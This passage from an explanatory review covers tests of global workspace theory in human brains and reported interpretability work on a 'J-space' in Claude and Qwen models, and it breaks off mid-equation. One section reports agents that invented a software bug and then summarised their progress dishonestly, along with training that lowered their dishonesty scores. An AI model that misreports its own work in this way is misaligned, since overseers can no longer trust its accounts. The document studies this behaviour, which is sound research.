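If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts whatever people are aware of, its activity should show what they are seeing. This held for broad categories. A computer using data from prefrontal electrodes could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with over 95% using electrodes at the back of the brain. It could not identify which particular face or object people saw from the prefrontal electrodes. It could detect the direction a face was pointing only with the magnetic sensors, with 35% accuracy where guessing would give 33%, and even that signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

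Workspace theorists had also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity, called ignition, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the content of awareness changes both times. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed both bursts. The same analysis found both bursts at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was able to detect the pattern.

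The third prediction was that the prefrontal cortex would briefly synchronise with areas that respond to particular categories. The measure agreed on in advance showed no such link, but a different measure that the teams tried afterwards showed one at about the right time. The teams also didn't find the lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex that supporters of integrated information theory had predicted.

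These results bear more on how the brain might implement a workspace than on what a workspace is for. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested the theories' biological proposals, and that a theorist could change these while keeping the computational core. For example, a brain might make information widely available through other areas, or without a sudden burst. Participants saw every picture clearly and only had to spot targets, so the experiment didn't compare what people can do with and without awareness, or require them to do anything new with what they saw.

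The missing details are still a problem for the theory. People could see which way a face was pointing, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything they are aware of, it should have contained that information. A defender could reply that conscious access requires only that information be ready for use, and that nobody was using the face's direction. But then the broadcast would be something that can happen to conscious information rather than what makes it conscious.

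Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition well established, citing experiments with stimuli at the threshold of visibility, where the brain's response tends to be either strong or weak, with little in between. That evidence concerns the moment when something enters awareness, and the 2025 test found prefrontal responses at that moment. However, seen and unseen trials also differ in what people decide, report and remember, and Ferrante and colleagues chose clearly visible pictures partly to avoid these differences.

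*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the lesson about measurement matters more, because some other theories make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex. Recordings from single neurons, which the 2025 test lacked, could help. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice.

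### Which abilities still seem to need awareness

In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache recommend several tests of conscious access, including trace conditioning, exclusion and a test that uses patterns of sounds. After hearing "AAAAB" many times, people expect the B, even though it breaks the run of As. If they hear "AAAAA" instead, nothing changes from one sound to the next, but the sequence as a whole is wrong. The brain still responds to the change from A to B during sleep and coma. According to Dehaene and Naccache, noticing that the whole sequence is wrong depends on consciousness.

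Supporters of the theory compiled this list, and the evidence for its items varies in strength. Sleep and coma change far more in the brain than awareness of a sound, so a failure to notice the odd sequence could have other causes. The case for trace conditioning depends heavily on a correlation. The evidence from exclusion tasks is more convincing, because people get the wrong answer precisely when information they are unaware of influences them.

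The best-supported claim is that people need awareness to set up a new combination of steps. The hidden instruction to add had no effect in two large experiments, and people failed to chain two operations that they could do separately. People don't seem to need awareness to perform a single practised operation, or to be nudged towards a response they have already prepared.

Claims of more sophisticated unconscious processing have tended to weaken in larger studies. Tal and Mudrik cite a 2011 study in which Mudrik and her colleagues reported that people could unconsciously combine an object with the scene around it. Larger studies, including one of hers, failed to replicate the effect. This pattern makes the remaining positive results less credible, but it can't show that unconscious reasoning is impossible, because a stimulus strong enough to reason with may be too strong to keep out of awareness.

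### Testing whether awareness makes the difference

That last possibility is the main obstacle to concluding that awareness *causes* flexible thinking. Experimenters usually make people unaware of something by weakening it or cutting it short. A weak or brief signal could leave people unaware and also be too poor to use in reasoning that takes several steps. Awareness and flexibility would then rise and fall together even if neither affected the other.

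A better experiment would keep the strength of the signal the same and change only awareness. Suppose researchers found two masks that each let people identify a digit 75% of the time, but people said they saw the digit on 70% of trials with one mask and 30% with the other. The researchers could assign the masks at random and ask people to add 2 to the digit and compare the result with 5. If people did equally well with both masks, awareness would seem to add nothing beyond a good signal. If they did better with the mask that let them see the digit more often, signal strength couldn't easily explain the difference.

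Researchers would need to match performance on each single step, including addition and comparison, because two masks might preserve the digit's identity equally well but affect other processing differently. They would also need to analyse every trial by the mask people received, whatever they reported seeing, because selecting the "seen" trials would bring back the bias that Shanks described.

Blindsight allows a version of the same test within one person. An experimenter could dim a target in the patient's healthy field until he located it no more accurately than in his blind field, and then ask him, in each field, to name the place where it hadn't appeared. If he succeeded only in the healthy field, a weak signal would no longer be a good explanation for his failure in the blind one. The injury might still explain it, since it could have cut the route to the areas that apply the rule.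 Repeating the comparison in healthy people with different kinds of mask would help separate the effect of awareness from the effect of damage to a particular route.

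## Whether language models form a workspace through training

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude models contain a small set of internal states that work in many ways like conscious access. Nobody designed the models to have them. To find these states, the team looked only for internal activity that disposes a model to say a particular word. They then tested whether the same states also respond to instructions, carry the steps of silent reasoning and supply information to many operations, as workspace theory predicts. Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

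### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and one position in a text passes through the later layers, and attention spreads it to later positions, so the vectors at the top of the network change slightly too. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the effect. These effects are recorded in a table called a Jacobian, where each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector per unit change in one number at the earlier layer.

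A Jacobian from a single text mixes up what an internal state generally disposes the model to say with what it happens to do in that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take an average:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*final(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)

Here *h*ₗ(*t*) is the vector at layer *l* and position *t*, and *h*final(*t*′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and gives one matrix per layer. The model's own output matrix, the unembedding *W*U, then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

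lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*U norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

The norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Sorting the scores gives a list of words that the state at that layer makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

An example with invented numbers shows why the averaging matters. Suppose one internal direction raises the score for "eight" by 5 in a question about spiders' legs but has no effect on it in 99 other texts, for an average effect of 0.05. Another direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in all 100 texts, for an average effect of 1. The lens links the second direction to "spider" but gives little weight to the first, because its effect on "eight" depended on that one question.

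Two older methods also turn internal states into lists of words. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to each layer, as if every layer used the same format as the final one. The tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. On a two-step question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens gives meaningless fragments until 58% of the way up the layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% onwards and misses the intermediate step, "Mars", because it is trained to predict the final output.

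### J-space, swaps and ablations

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, given by a row of *W*U*J*ₗ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of all these directions could produce almost any vector. J-space contains only the vectors made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space part of an internal state is the closest such vector to that state, and it never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance in the model's activity. The contents of J-space are mostly readable between 38% and 92% of the way up the network.

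A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts and leaves everything else alone. If a state contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of the "ant" direction, the swap subtracts 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 of "ant". In general, if *V* holds the two directions and *c* the two amounts, the new state is

*h*new = *h* + *V*(*c*swapped − *c*)

A double-strength swap subtracts and adds twice as much, which here would be 5 units.

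Researchers ablate, or remove, a concept by setting the state's component along that concept's direction to zero. They can do this for one concept or for the most active concepts at each position.

### Putting a concept into words

In the first experiment, the model had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". They used 14 categories.

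This result alone is unsurprising, because the researchers had picked these directions for their effect on the model's output. A more informative question is whether the model could report the concept equally well from the rest of its activity. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's state as it was about to respond to "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the result.

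The researchers repeated the swaps with each part separately, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. Swapping the word directions succeeded in 88% of trials. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, which stopped later layers from putting the new concept back into J-space.

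Because of the scaling, these percentages compare changes of equal size. In the original states, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the rest. The result therefore shows that J-space is far more effective for its size, but doesn't measure how much each part normally contributes.

Another experiment tested whether the model could report a concept that it wasn't about to say. The researchers told it that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and asked what it noticed. While it read the question, they added the "lightning" direction. The model didn't say "lightning" until the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. It named the implanted concept in most trials. Adding the part of a concept outside J-space produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

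### Holding something in mind while copying

People can think about lunch while copying out an address. To test whether the model could do something similar, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven". The copied sentence contained no trace of either task.

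A comparison in the paper's appendix weakens the case that this is deliberate control. Just mentioning the fruit or the sum somewhere in the prompt put it into J-space in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about a concept left the concept about as active as a mention did. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to its task made the concept much less active than a mention did, which is better evidence of control.

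Instructions also changed J-space much more than the rest of the model's activity. In one case, the model read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine it was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a separate measure of how Python-like the code seemed, which excluded J-space, hardly changed. So the model could hold the idea of Python while still processing the text as JavaScript. Across four properties, including verb tense and capitalization, real examples shifted the equivalent measures by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine the property shifted them by about one at most.

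The contents of J-space also depend on what the model is asked. The researchers asked the model either to predict the next word of a passage or to name that word's part of speech, then gave it a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model got both right, but adjective-related words appeared in the lens only when it had to name the part of speech, so predicting an adjective evidently didn't require the label.

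### Silent steps of reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" made the model answer "6".

They tested this on 50 two-step questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The swap changed the model's top answer to the one that matched the replacement in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

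Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. This counts against another possible explanation, that the "spider" direction already contains a little of "eight" and the swap changes the answer directly, without a second step.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured the intermediate concepts without the lens. For each concept, they averaged the model's states over questions that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. J-space accounted for 10–15% of the variance of the resulting vector. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space amounts fixed, so most of the effect of swapping the rest seems to have come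 from changes to J-space at a later layer.

Other tests covered planning and arithmetic. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", J-space contained "fight" before the model began the next line, which ended with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in J-space changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens in that order at successively higher layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, because 63 + 7 = 70. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 more likely, because 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. The same number therefore had different effects depending on which step used it. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition outside J-space.

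Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation and found these experiments the most convincing part. He was particularly persuaded by a game in which the model had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and switch if the outcome had made it sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words for repeating or switching, as appropriate, and swapping them reversed the model's choice. Nanda thought the model had stored its decision there and then used it, and could think of no other good explanation.

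### One concept, many uses

A workspace should also let one piece of information serve many purposes. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in J-space while the model completed sentences about France's capital, main language and continent. The model completed each sentence as if it were about China.

The full test had 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. With 12 swaps for each kind, there were 192 trials. The new answer became the model's first choice in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. However, an intervention that large may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

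Success varied widely by category. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, number-word swaps in none, and month and animal swaps together in 34 of 96. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space. The number-word swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside J-space, or because its representation of them doesn't line up with the lens's directions for number words. The second explanation is plausible because swaps of 21 and 42 worked in the longer sum.

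Even the success with countries may have a simpler explanation. Nanda points out that "France" and "Paris" could share a general French component, which combines with another for "capital city". Replacing the French component with a Chinese one could then change many answers at once without any process looking up facts about the country. The difference in timing counts against this explanation for the two-step questions, but Gurnee and colleagues report no similar check for the 16 kinds of question here.

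### A passage in Spanish and a line of 46 characters

If J-space resembles conscious access, well-practised processing should mostly work without it. The best tests of this give the model different tasks that depend on the same information.

In one, the model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question that came with it:

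| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

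Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap in nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the lens for all the tasks. So the word's presence in J-space doesn't show that the model is using it, and researchers can't tell from the lens alone which tasks depend on it.

The passage itself could also explain the continuation result, because the swap left its Spanish words unchanged. A model can continue in Spanish from those words even if it would also have used the label. The question about a change of language is even weaker evidence. A swap exchanges the amounts of Spanish and French, so if both were in J-space, both would still be there afterwards, and "yes" would still be the right answer even for a model that relied on J-space.

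A second experiment used line length. To continue a passage with short lines, the model has to track how many characters it has written so that it can break the line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 11 passages and three tasks: continue the text, state the line length, or give the first letter of that number. They swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at every position.

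When asked for the length of one passage, the model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", or "S" (as in "sixty") after the swap. Numbers appeared in the lens at even more positions for the first-letter question than for the direct one, although the model didn't have to output a number. When it only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared, and the swap didn't affect where it broke the line.

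That last result adds little, because a swap can hardly change anything when neither number is in J-space. Two other results are more informative: the model broke its lines in roughly the right place while the lens showed no number, and numbers appeared as soon as a question required one. This is very similar to how people can follow a rhythm without counting and start to count when someone asks how many beats there were. The model must represent length in some other way, but the lens doesn't show whether that is a fast routine or a form of the number that the lens can't detect.

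### Suppressing J-space in fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues then removed much of J-space at once. At each position, they ablated the ten most active word directions over a range of layers, using a wider range for heavier ablations. They spared the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from giving its answer.

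Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In ordinary text it changed far fewer predictions, mostly ones that depended on the wider context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The researchers then compared 14 tasks:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
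| Performance well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
| Much less harm with written steps than without | Maths word problems, with and without written reasoning |

The maths result supports the idea that written reasoning can do part of what the workspace does, because ablating the workspace causes much more harm when the model has to hold intermediate results internally.

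The other tasks divide less neatly into automatic and flexible ones. Trivia questions fit this division especially poorly, because recalling a fact in one step should be automatic. The rows also differ in the kind of answer they require. The model chooses from a few possible answers or finds the answer in the text in every top-row task, but has to produce its own answer in every middle-row task. Ablation might therefore interfere with producing content in general. The maths comparison avoids this problem, since the model produces its own answer with or without written steps.

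Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the result in two ways. It describes the ablation as "deleting the J-space entirely", although the researchers removed ten directions at a time and about 25 are typically active. It also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve J-space, without mentioning the trivia questions.

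The definition of "automatic" poses a more basic difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from J-space could define automatic processing in a language model, but admit that they can't predict which tasks will need J-space. If "automatic" means "unaffected by ablating J-space", automatic tasks survive ablation by definition. Psychologists avoid this circularity by using separate signs of automaticity, such as how much practice someone has had and whether a second task interferes. Researchers could similarly predict from the training data which tasks a model has practised most before ablating J-space.

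### Naming a country and avoiding it

Another experiment resembles the exclusion tasks that psychologists use to test awareness. The model read a sentence that hinted at a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a well-known tower made of iron. It then had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. The model normally got all 63 items right in both versions.

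Removing "France" from the lower part of the workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model should have named a different country, it became about five times as likely to say "France". Removing another country instead increased these errors much less.

Similarly, the blindsight patient described earlier tended to name the location he was supposed to avoid. In both cases, information could still produce a direct answer but could no longer be used to follow a rule that required a different one. The model experiment has the advantage that the researchers removed one known concept, whereas an injury to the visual cortex changes many things at once.

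Removing "France" from the upper workspace layers instead made the model less likely to say the word in either version. In those layers, the direction seems to represent an intention to say the word more than a thought about the country. So the same word in the lens can have different roles at different depths.

### What training produces

A language model first learns to predict the next token in text. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found J-space in a model that had been through only the first stage, so training on prediction alone is enough to produce it. They don't know how early in training it appears or whether it develops gradually, and they studied mostly large models.

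Nanda suggests why prediction might have this effect. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which will be useful. Many other names may also bring up the idea of basketball, and many later processes may use it, so it helps to represent it the same way each time. Outputting the word "basketball" is one of those uses, which may be why directions linked to words are a good guide to the shared format. If only one process ever uses a piece of information, a shared format has no such benefit, and the model may store the information in some other form.

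The second stage of training changes what J-space contains. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While the fully trained model was still reading the message, its lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". The earlier version's lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same point, as it did for a normal dose.

Gurnee and colleagues also used training to test their account. If a model reasons with the same representations it would use to speak, changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and trained it to answer a question about its principles. They then tested it without such questions on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score,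 on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

After the researchers ablated 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same ablation made no difference to the original model, which is good evidence that the new behaviour depended on those directions. On a second set of tests, ablation reversed only part of the improvement and made the original model worse too. Nanda liked the method but thought it could have come from several theories of how language models work, so he didn't count it as much support for this one.

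### Concepts longer than one token

The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. "Photosynthesis" takes several, so the lens can at best show the fragment "phot". Conversely, Butlin and colleagues note that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have a direction although they mean the same thing. A list of words also doesn't show how the ideas fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of one thought or three separate ones.

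This makes failures hard to interpret. When a swap doesn't work, the model may not be using a workspace for that task, or it may be using a direction that the lens can't find.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a method they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that led up to the word without using it. They averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages and adjusted for what all the words had in common. When they used the resulting directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model changed the nationality it gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The Jacobian lens got much worse for words with more tokens, but the template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early. But its success suggests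 that at least some failures come from the limits of the Jacobian lens.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers studied their company's own models, whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect. The company also chose the reviewers whose comments it published. This makes it especially valuable to replicate the work on models that anyone can download, and the team released code for doing so.

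Nanda carried one out with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They built their lens from only 25 texts, which should have been enough, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten worked nearly as well as 1,000. The results were mixed:

| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
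| Holding something in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in questions in other languages | Replicated |
| Recognising what a misspelt word should be | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because related words ranked highly |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
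| Planning rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that he replicated the core claims. He suggests that the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model, and that the two-step questions were too easy because they used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. These explanations are reasonable, but the two-step questions, rhymes and arithmetic provided much of the best evidence that Claude reasons through J-space. The replication is therefore much stronger evidence that another company's model has readable intermediate concepts than that the model uses them to reason.

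Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the team also found that these tokens appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. When the researchers pushed the model's activity away from these tokens, the model became less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Ablating the tokens had little effect, however, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

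*JLence*, another project, rebuilt the method from its description for small Qwen and Gemma models. Its calculated Jacobians agreed to within about 1–2% with direct measurements of what happens after a small change. This is a useful check on the mathematics, but it doesn't show what J-space does in those models.

The experiments on the Spanish passage, the line lengths and the 14 tasks would be the most important to replicate for the division between automatic and flexible processing. Nanda's published results on Qwen don't include any of them.

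## Whether what forms in language models is a global workspace

A model could have internal states that it can report, hold in mind and reason with, and still not have a global workspace. In their commentary on Anthropic's paper, Butlin and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- A privileged set: some of the model's representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible control.
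- A privileged stream: those representations also form a unit. They compete for limited room, the current contents influence what enters next, and they affect the rest of the model through shared mechanisms.
- A global workspace: the stream also links separate modules and broadcasts the same content to all of them, as the theory describes.

Researchers can gather evidence for a set of accessible representations by testing one concept at a time, as in the experiments that swapped "spider" for "ant". To show that the representations form a stream, they need evidence about how the contents affect each other. Butlin and colleagues imagine a model in which some accessible representations serve arithmetic and others serve creative writing, with separate inputs and outputs and little influence on each other. Each representation could pass the tests of report and reasoning, but together they would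 not form a stream. To show that the model has a global workspace, researchers would also have to find the modules.

Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. They see signs of a stream but are not yet convinced that there is one. They accept calling what Anthropic found a "global workspace", as long as readers understand that it differs from the traditional picture.

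They also warn against equating J-space with whatever workspace the model may have. The Jacobian lens is tied to single tokens, so measurements of J-space as a whole, such as its capacity, may differ from those of the real workspace.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* makes the more basic objection that J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness because it consists of whatever the model can put into words. This is a strong objection to using the lens to look for felt experience, since the lens could never reveal an experience the model couldn't describe. It is a much weaker objection to the claims about function, which experiments could have contradicted. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" might have changed which animal the model named without changing its answer about the number of legs.

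### Room for about six unrelated words

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many word directions are active at once by reconstructing the model's internal state from more and more of them. They stopped when adding another direction improved the reconstruction less than it would have with a set of random directions. In the middle layers, the typical number was about 25.

Several of the 25 words can belong to one idea, so 25 isn't directly comparable to the roughly four unrelated items people can hold in mind without rehearsal. To get closer to a count of ideas, the team had the model read lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which list words were among the lens's top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present, mostly the latest ones, and the number stayed the same as the list went on. Any single layer had only one or two,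 so the model holds more by keeping different words at different layers.

Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the model had read only "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Within a few items, it showed nearly all 80 words in the category, including those the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category through many of its members at once. When a list of animals changed to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. Within a category, words stayed long after the model had read them, so they disappear when the topic changes rather than as more tokens pass.

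Dehaene and Naccache had suggested that the 25 directions might amount to a single "state of mind", and they take the list results as support.

New contents displace old ones, which is some evidence for a stream but weaker evidence of limited capacity. A model reading a list of unrelated words does not need the tenth word when it reaches the twentieth, and attention can retrieve it later if necessary. The figure of six may therefore reflect how much is useful at that moment rather than how much the model can hold. A task that required ten unrelated words at once would test capacity better. The count could also be too low, as Butlin and colleagues point out, because the lens misses some contents.

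### A sharp switch between two countries

The neuronal version of workspace theory predicts ignition, in which a content enters the workspace suddenly and completely. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something like it by giving the model a blend of two words. If *e*A and *e*B are the input vectors for two countries, the blend is

*e*(*α*) = (1 − *α*)*e*B + *α**e*A

An *α* of 0.3 means the input is 30% country A and 70% country B. The team put such blends into sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the internal state had moved from its position for pure B (scored 0) towards its position for pure A (scored 1).

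In the early layers, the score rose roughly in step with the blend. From about 38% of the way up the network, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and flipped between them at a threshold. Most other signs that the workspace begins at that depth come from the lens and could be artefacts of it. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is good evidence that something in the model changes there.

It is less clear that the change is ignition. With the most ambiguous blends, the J-space part of the state had usually settled on one country by halfway up the layers, while the rest was often still in between and settled a little higher. The sharp switch therefore happens slightly earlier in J-space but isn't confined to it. A simpler explanation is that the layers may have learned to turn anything odd into the nearest familiar word, because a language model only receives whole tokens in training. Ignition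 also concerns whether a weak stimulus enters the workspace at all, which this experiment couldn't test because every blend contained a country.

The clustering of scores near 0 and 1 also raises a statistical problem. A person may hear a faint sound on one trial and miss it on the next. A language model with fixed weights has the same internal state whenever it reads the same input, so researchers have to vary the sentence or the concept instead. Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, shows how this variation can create the appearance of two states. Suppose a model's response to a concept grows smoothly as it reads more clues, but one concept needs about four clues and another about eight. With six clues, the response is mostly high for the first and mostly low for the second, and the pooled results look like an all-or-none switch.

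Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets in which every response varied smoothly. Statistical models taken unchanged from a human test of ignition wrongly detected two states in 989 of them. Where the thresholds differed most, this error occurred in 651 of 1,000 datasets. A version adapted to language models produced no false positives and detected two states in 599 of the 600 datasets that had them, though its margins of error were too narrow in half of the smooth settings. Van Rooyen has not yet reported a confirmatory result from a real language model.

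This is a reason to discount the clustering, because Gurnee and colleagues pooled different sentences to get it. It doesn't undermine their main result, because they still found an abrupt switch when they varied the blend within each sentence and lined up the sentences by their individual thresholds.

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) measured how suddenly information appears from one layer to the next. For 12 open models, Rahbar trained simple classifiers to read facts such as grammatical correctness from each layer, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across layers. The average steepness was 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a design without attention. Rahbar attributes the difference to attention, which can send information anywhere in the text.

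But Rahbar had also predicted that clearer input would produce steeper curves, and it didn't. Some models had their steepest curves when most of the input was missing. That counts against calling the effect ignition, which is a claim about how responses change with the strength of a stimulus. The steepness values are also hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, the number of layers the main part of the rise takes is 4.39 divided by the steepness. This gives 0.03 layers for the transformers and 0.06 for Mamba, a difference too small to detect with one measurement per layer.

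### How widely the contents spread

A broadcast in a transformer can go up through the layers at one position in the text and across to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues measured both directions.

For the upward route, they fed single directions into the small network in each layer and compared the size of the output with the output for random directions:

gain(*v*) = output size for *v* / median output size for random directions

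The gain for J-space directions was about 1 in the layers before the workspace and reached about 10 in the workspace layers. For the directions that individual neurons write to, it stayed near 1 in all layers. The figure is approximate because, in normal use, a direction never occurs alone and the rest of the state affects the response.

To study how information travels across positions, the team examined attention heads, the units within each layer that copy information from earlier tokens. They switched off the 1% of heads that copied J-space directions most strongly and accurately. The model's success rate at naming a thought that researchers had implanted fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's choice of next word at only 5% of positions, compared with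 2% for the random heads.

The same heads affected another behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated J-space, the model described its own experiences, and those of imaginary people, in a flatter and more mechanical way. Switching off the relaying heads alone produced about a third of that drop in experiential language. (This concerns how the model writes about experience, and doesn't tell us whether it has any.)

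Butlin and colleagues would expect a stream to have shared machinery of this kind, but they find the evidence inconclusive. The scores are averages, so each head might relay only a part of J-space. They also point out that the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, and such directions could be unusually influential without having anything else in common. A stronger test would switch off the same heads while the model answers two-step questions, plans rhymes and does silent arithmetic. If the model then failed at all three tasks, separate routes would be a much less likely explanation.

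### No clear modules and no known way in

In workspace theory, modules need a workspace because they can't otherwise share information. No part of a transformer is isolated in this way, since every layer reads the same residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside J-space consists of separate modules.

They do have evidence of a lot of specialised activity outside J-space. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into a large number of simpler features, they found that at most about 15% of features lined up with J-space, excluding those that merely produce the next word. Many of the others tracked details such as the variable in a programming loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation. But specialised activity need not be organised into modules. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a language model may be a mass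 of circuits of very different sizes and degrees of independence, which would make it unclear what broadcasting to every module would mean. They add that the brain may not have neat modules either, so their absence from language models counts more against a literal match with the theory than against a useful resemblance.

Nobody, including Gurnee and colleagues, knows how a representation gets into J-space. Something must select it, because line length appears there only when a question requires it. The mechanism matters for the claim of a stream, because the present contents of a stream should help determine what comes next. The silent arithmetic provides some evidence of this, since changing 21 to 63 changed the later results to match. But that shows only that one step feeds the next within a single calculation, not that everything in J-space at a given moment influences what can enter.

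### Whether depth or rereading can replace loops

A transformer's forward pass has none of the loops that keep information active in the brain. Tait (2026) argues in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* that a standard transformer therefore lacks a global workspace. On Tait's account, a workspace needs parallel units that compete to submit information, receive the winning information back and process it again. Information in a standard transformer never returns for a second round, so on this account J-space is only a name for what passes from each layer to the next.

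Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can do the work of a loop for a limited time. Suppose a looped circuit applies the same operation *f* three times:

*x*₁ = *f*(*x*₀), *x*₂ = *f*(*x*₁), *x*₃ = *f*(*x*₂)

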